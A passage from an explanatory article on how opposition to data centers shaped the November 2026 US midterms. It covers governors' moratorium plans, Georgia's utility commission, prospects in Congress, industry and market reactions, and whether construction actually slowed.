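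A swing that broad must have had a national cause, and the cost of living, the war and Trump's unpopularity are all more plausible causes than data centers. Data centers were most likely an extra grievance that lost Republicans a little support in many places and perhaps decided a few close contests. That effect is smaller than many post-election headlines suggested, but it would still frighten a politician with a narrow majority.

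### What the winners can do

Crowley told the Associated Press two days after the election that he was discussing what to propose. His ideas include making developers disclose more about their water and energy use, requiring community support before a project proceeds, and protecting ratepayers from energy costs. Wisconsin Democrats also won both houses of the legislature, so he has a good chance of passing at least some of these ideas.

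Hinojosa had called on Abbott to halt new data center approvals until the Texas legislature could pass restrictions. Keisha Lance Bottoms, Georgia's governor-elect, and Hannah Pingree in Maine both wanted to pause construction statewide. Maine's legislature had already passed a moratorium bill, but it was vetoed. The new governors of Texas and Georgia will each face at least one Republican-controlled chamber, though this may be less of an obstacle than it sounds because Republicans in both states have constituents who dislike data centers.

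In Georgia, Democrats won a third seat on the five-member Public Service Commission, which sets the rates of the state's main utility, and took control of it for the first time since 1996. Wright had predicted that a federal loan for new power plants would help lower prices in the state. Whether it does will now depend partly on commissioners who won office by campaigning on electricity bills.

A moratorium was "not on the table" in Congress in early July, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). By November 18 the push for a pause was gaining support, *Daily on Energy* reported (Patteson and Merino, 2026), although Representative Guthrie remained firmly opposed. He will lose the chairmanship of the House Energy and Commerce Committee when Democrats take over in January. Kaptur, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that questioned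 Wright in April, is in line to chair that subcommittee.

Trump can veto a national moratorium, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. They could more easily attach conditions to the Energy Department's budget. The bill on grid costs that Guthrie's committee approved 52–0 in July has support in both parties, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the new members arrive.

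### How the industry and the White House responded

On November 5, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers and asked federal, state and local officials to write "clear rules for how the industry builds". Asking for rules goes further than signing a voluntary pledge, though OpenAI would like to influence those rules. National or state standards could also suit developers better than hundreds of local bans.

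The Data Center Coalition agreed that developers needed to keep building trust. Dan Diorio, one of its officials, said the industry expected winning candidates to try to deliver the moratoriums they had promised, and warned of "real world consequences". He said communities could miss out on tax revenue and payments from technology companies, and the country could lose some of the manufacturing investment that data centers encourage.

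The warning about revenue is serious for a place like Loudoun County, Virginia, which already relies on taxes from data centers. It is less serious for a township that has never had a data center, because its budget does not depend on the money. It is even less serious where the state has given up much of the tax in advance, as Texas has.

Shares of AI companies fell sharply after the vote, and on November 5 the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy stock index, sank to 11 percent below an earlier level. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so the fall doesn't show that anyone had stopped building. A lasting fall could slow construction by making it harder to raise money.

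On November 13, Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reported that the "data center dividend", an offer of money from Trump's side, appeared to have backfired. This counts against the idea that opponents mostly want a better deal, which had some support in earlier surveys. But respondents in those surveys were judging a developer's offer to cover costs or a hypothetical rebate. Many voters had just rejected Trump's party and may have reacted differently to the same kind of offer from him.

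Wright hardly figures in accounts of the aftermath.

### Whether construction slowed

The new governors and legislators do not take office until January, so none of their promises could have stopped a project by early December. The latest national counts, from before the election, showed construction still growing despite the cancellations.

On November 24, James Burke, the chief executive of the power producer Vistra, said the midterms had brought some clarity about data center development. He also said that the lists of projects waiting for a grid connection were "overstated across the country", especially in Texas, because developers had been speculating. Howland (2026) reported the remarks in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*. Vistra has reason to reassure its investors, but Burke's point fits the earlier figures on how little of the announced capacity was under active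 development. It also means that many projects nobody was ever going to build will disappear in the next year or two, and opponents will get credit for stopping some of them.

The local votes of November 3 will probably affect where projects are built more than how many are built. A developer who can't build in Wilmington can look in the next county, unless it also has a ban.

Texas and Georgia are among the main places where companies are building, so a real statewide pause there would block far more capacity than all the township moratoriums so far. Companies would then look to Virginia and Indiana, which did not elect governors in 2026, or to federal land such as Portsmouth. But Virginia and Indiana have strong opposition movements of their own, and sites with enough power are scarce, so some of the blocked capacity would probably come online years late or not at all.

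That depends on whether governors keep promises that would reduce investment in their states, and whether legislatures, whose sessions begin in the new year, agree. In December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, will decide whether to authorize bonds for two data center projects, and voters in Mandan, North Dakota, will decide on a ban.
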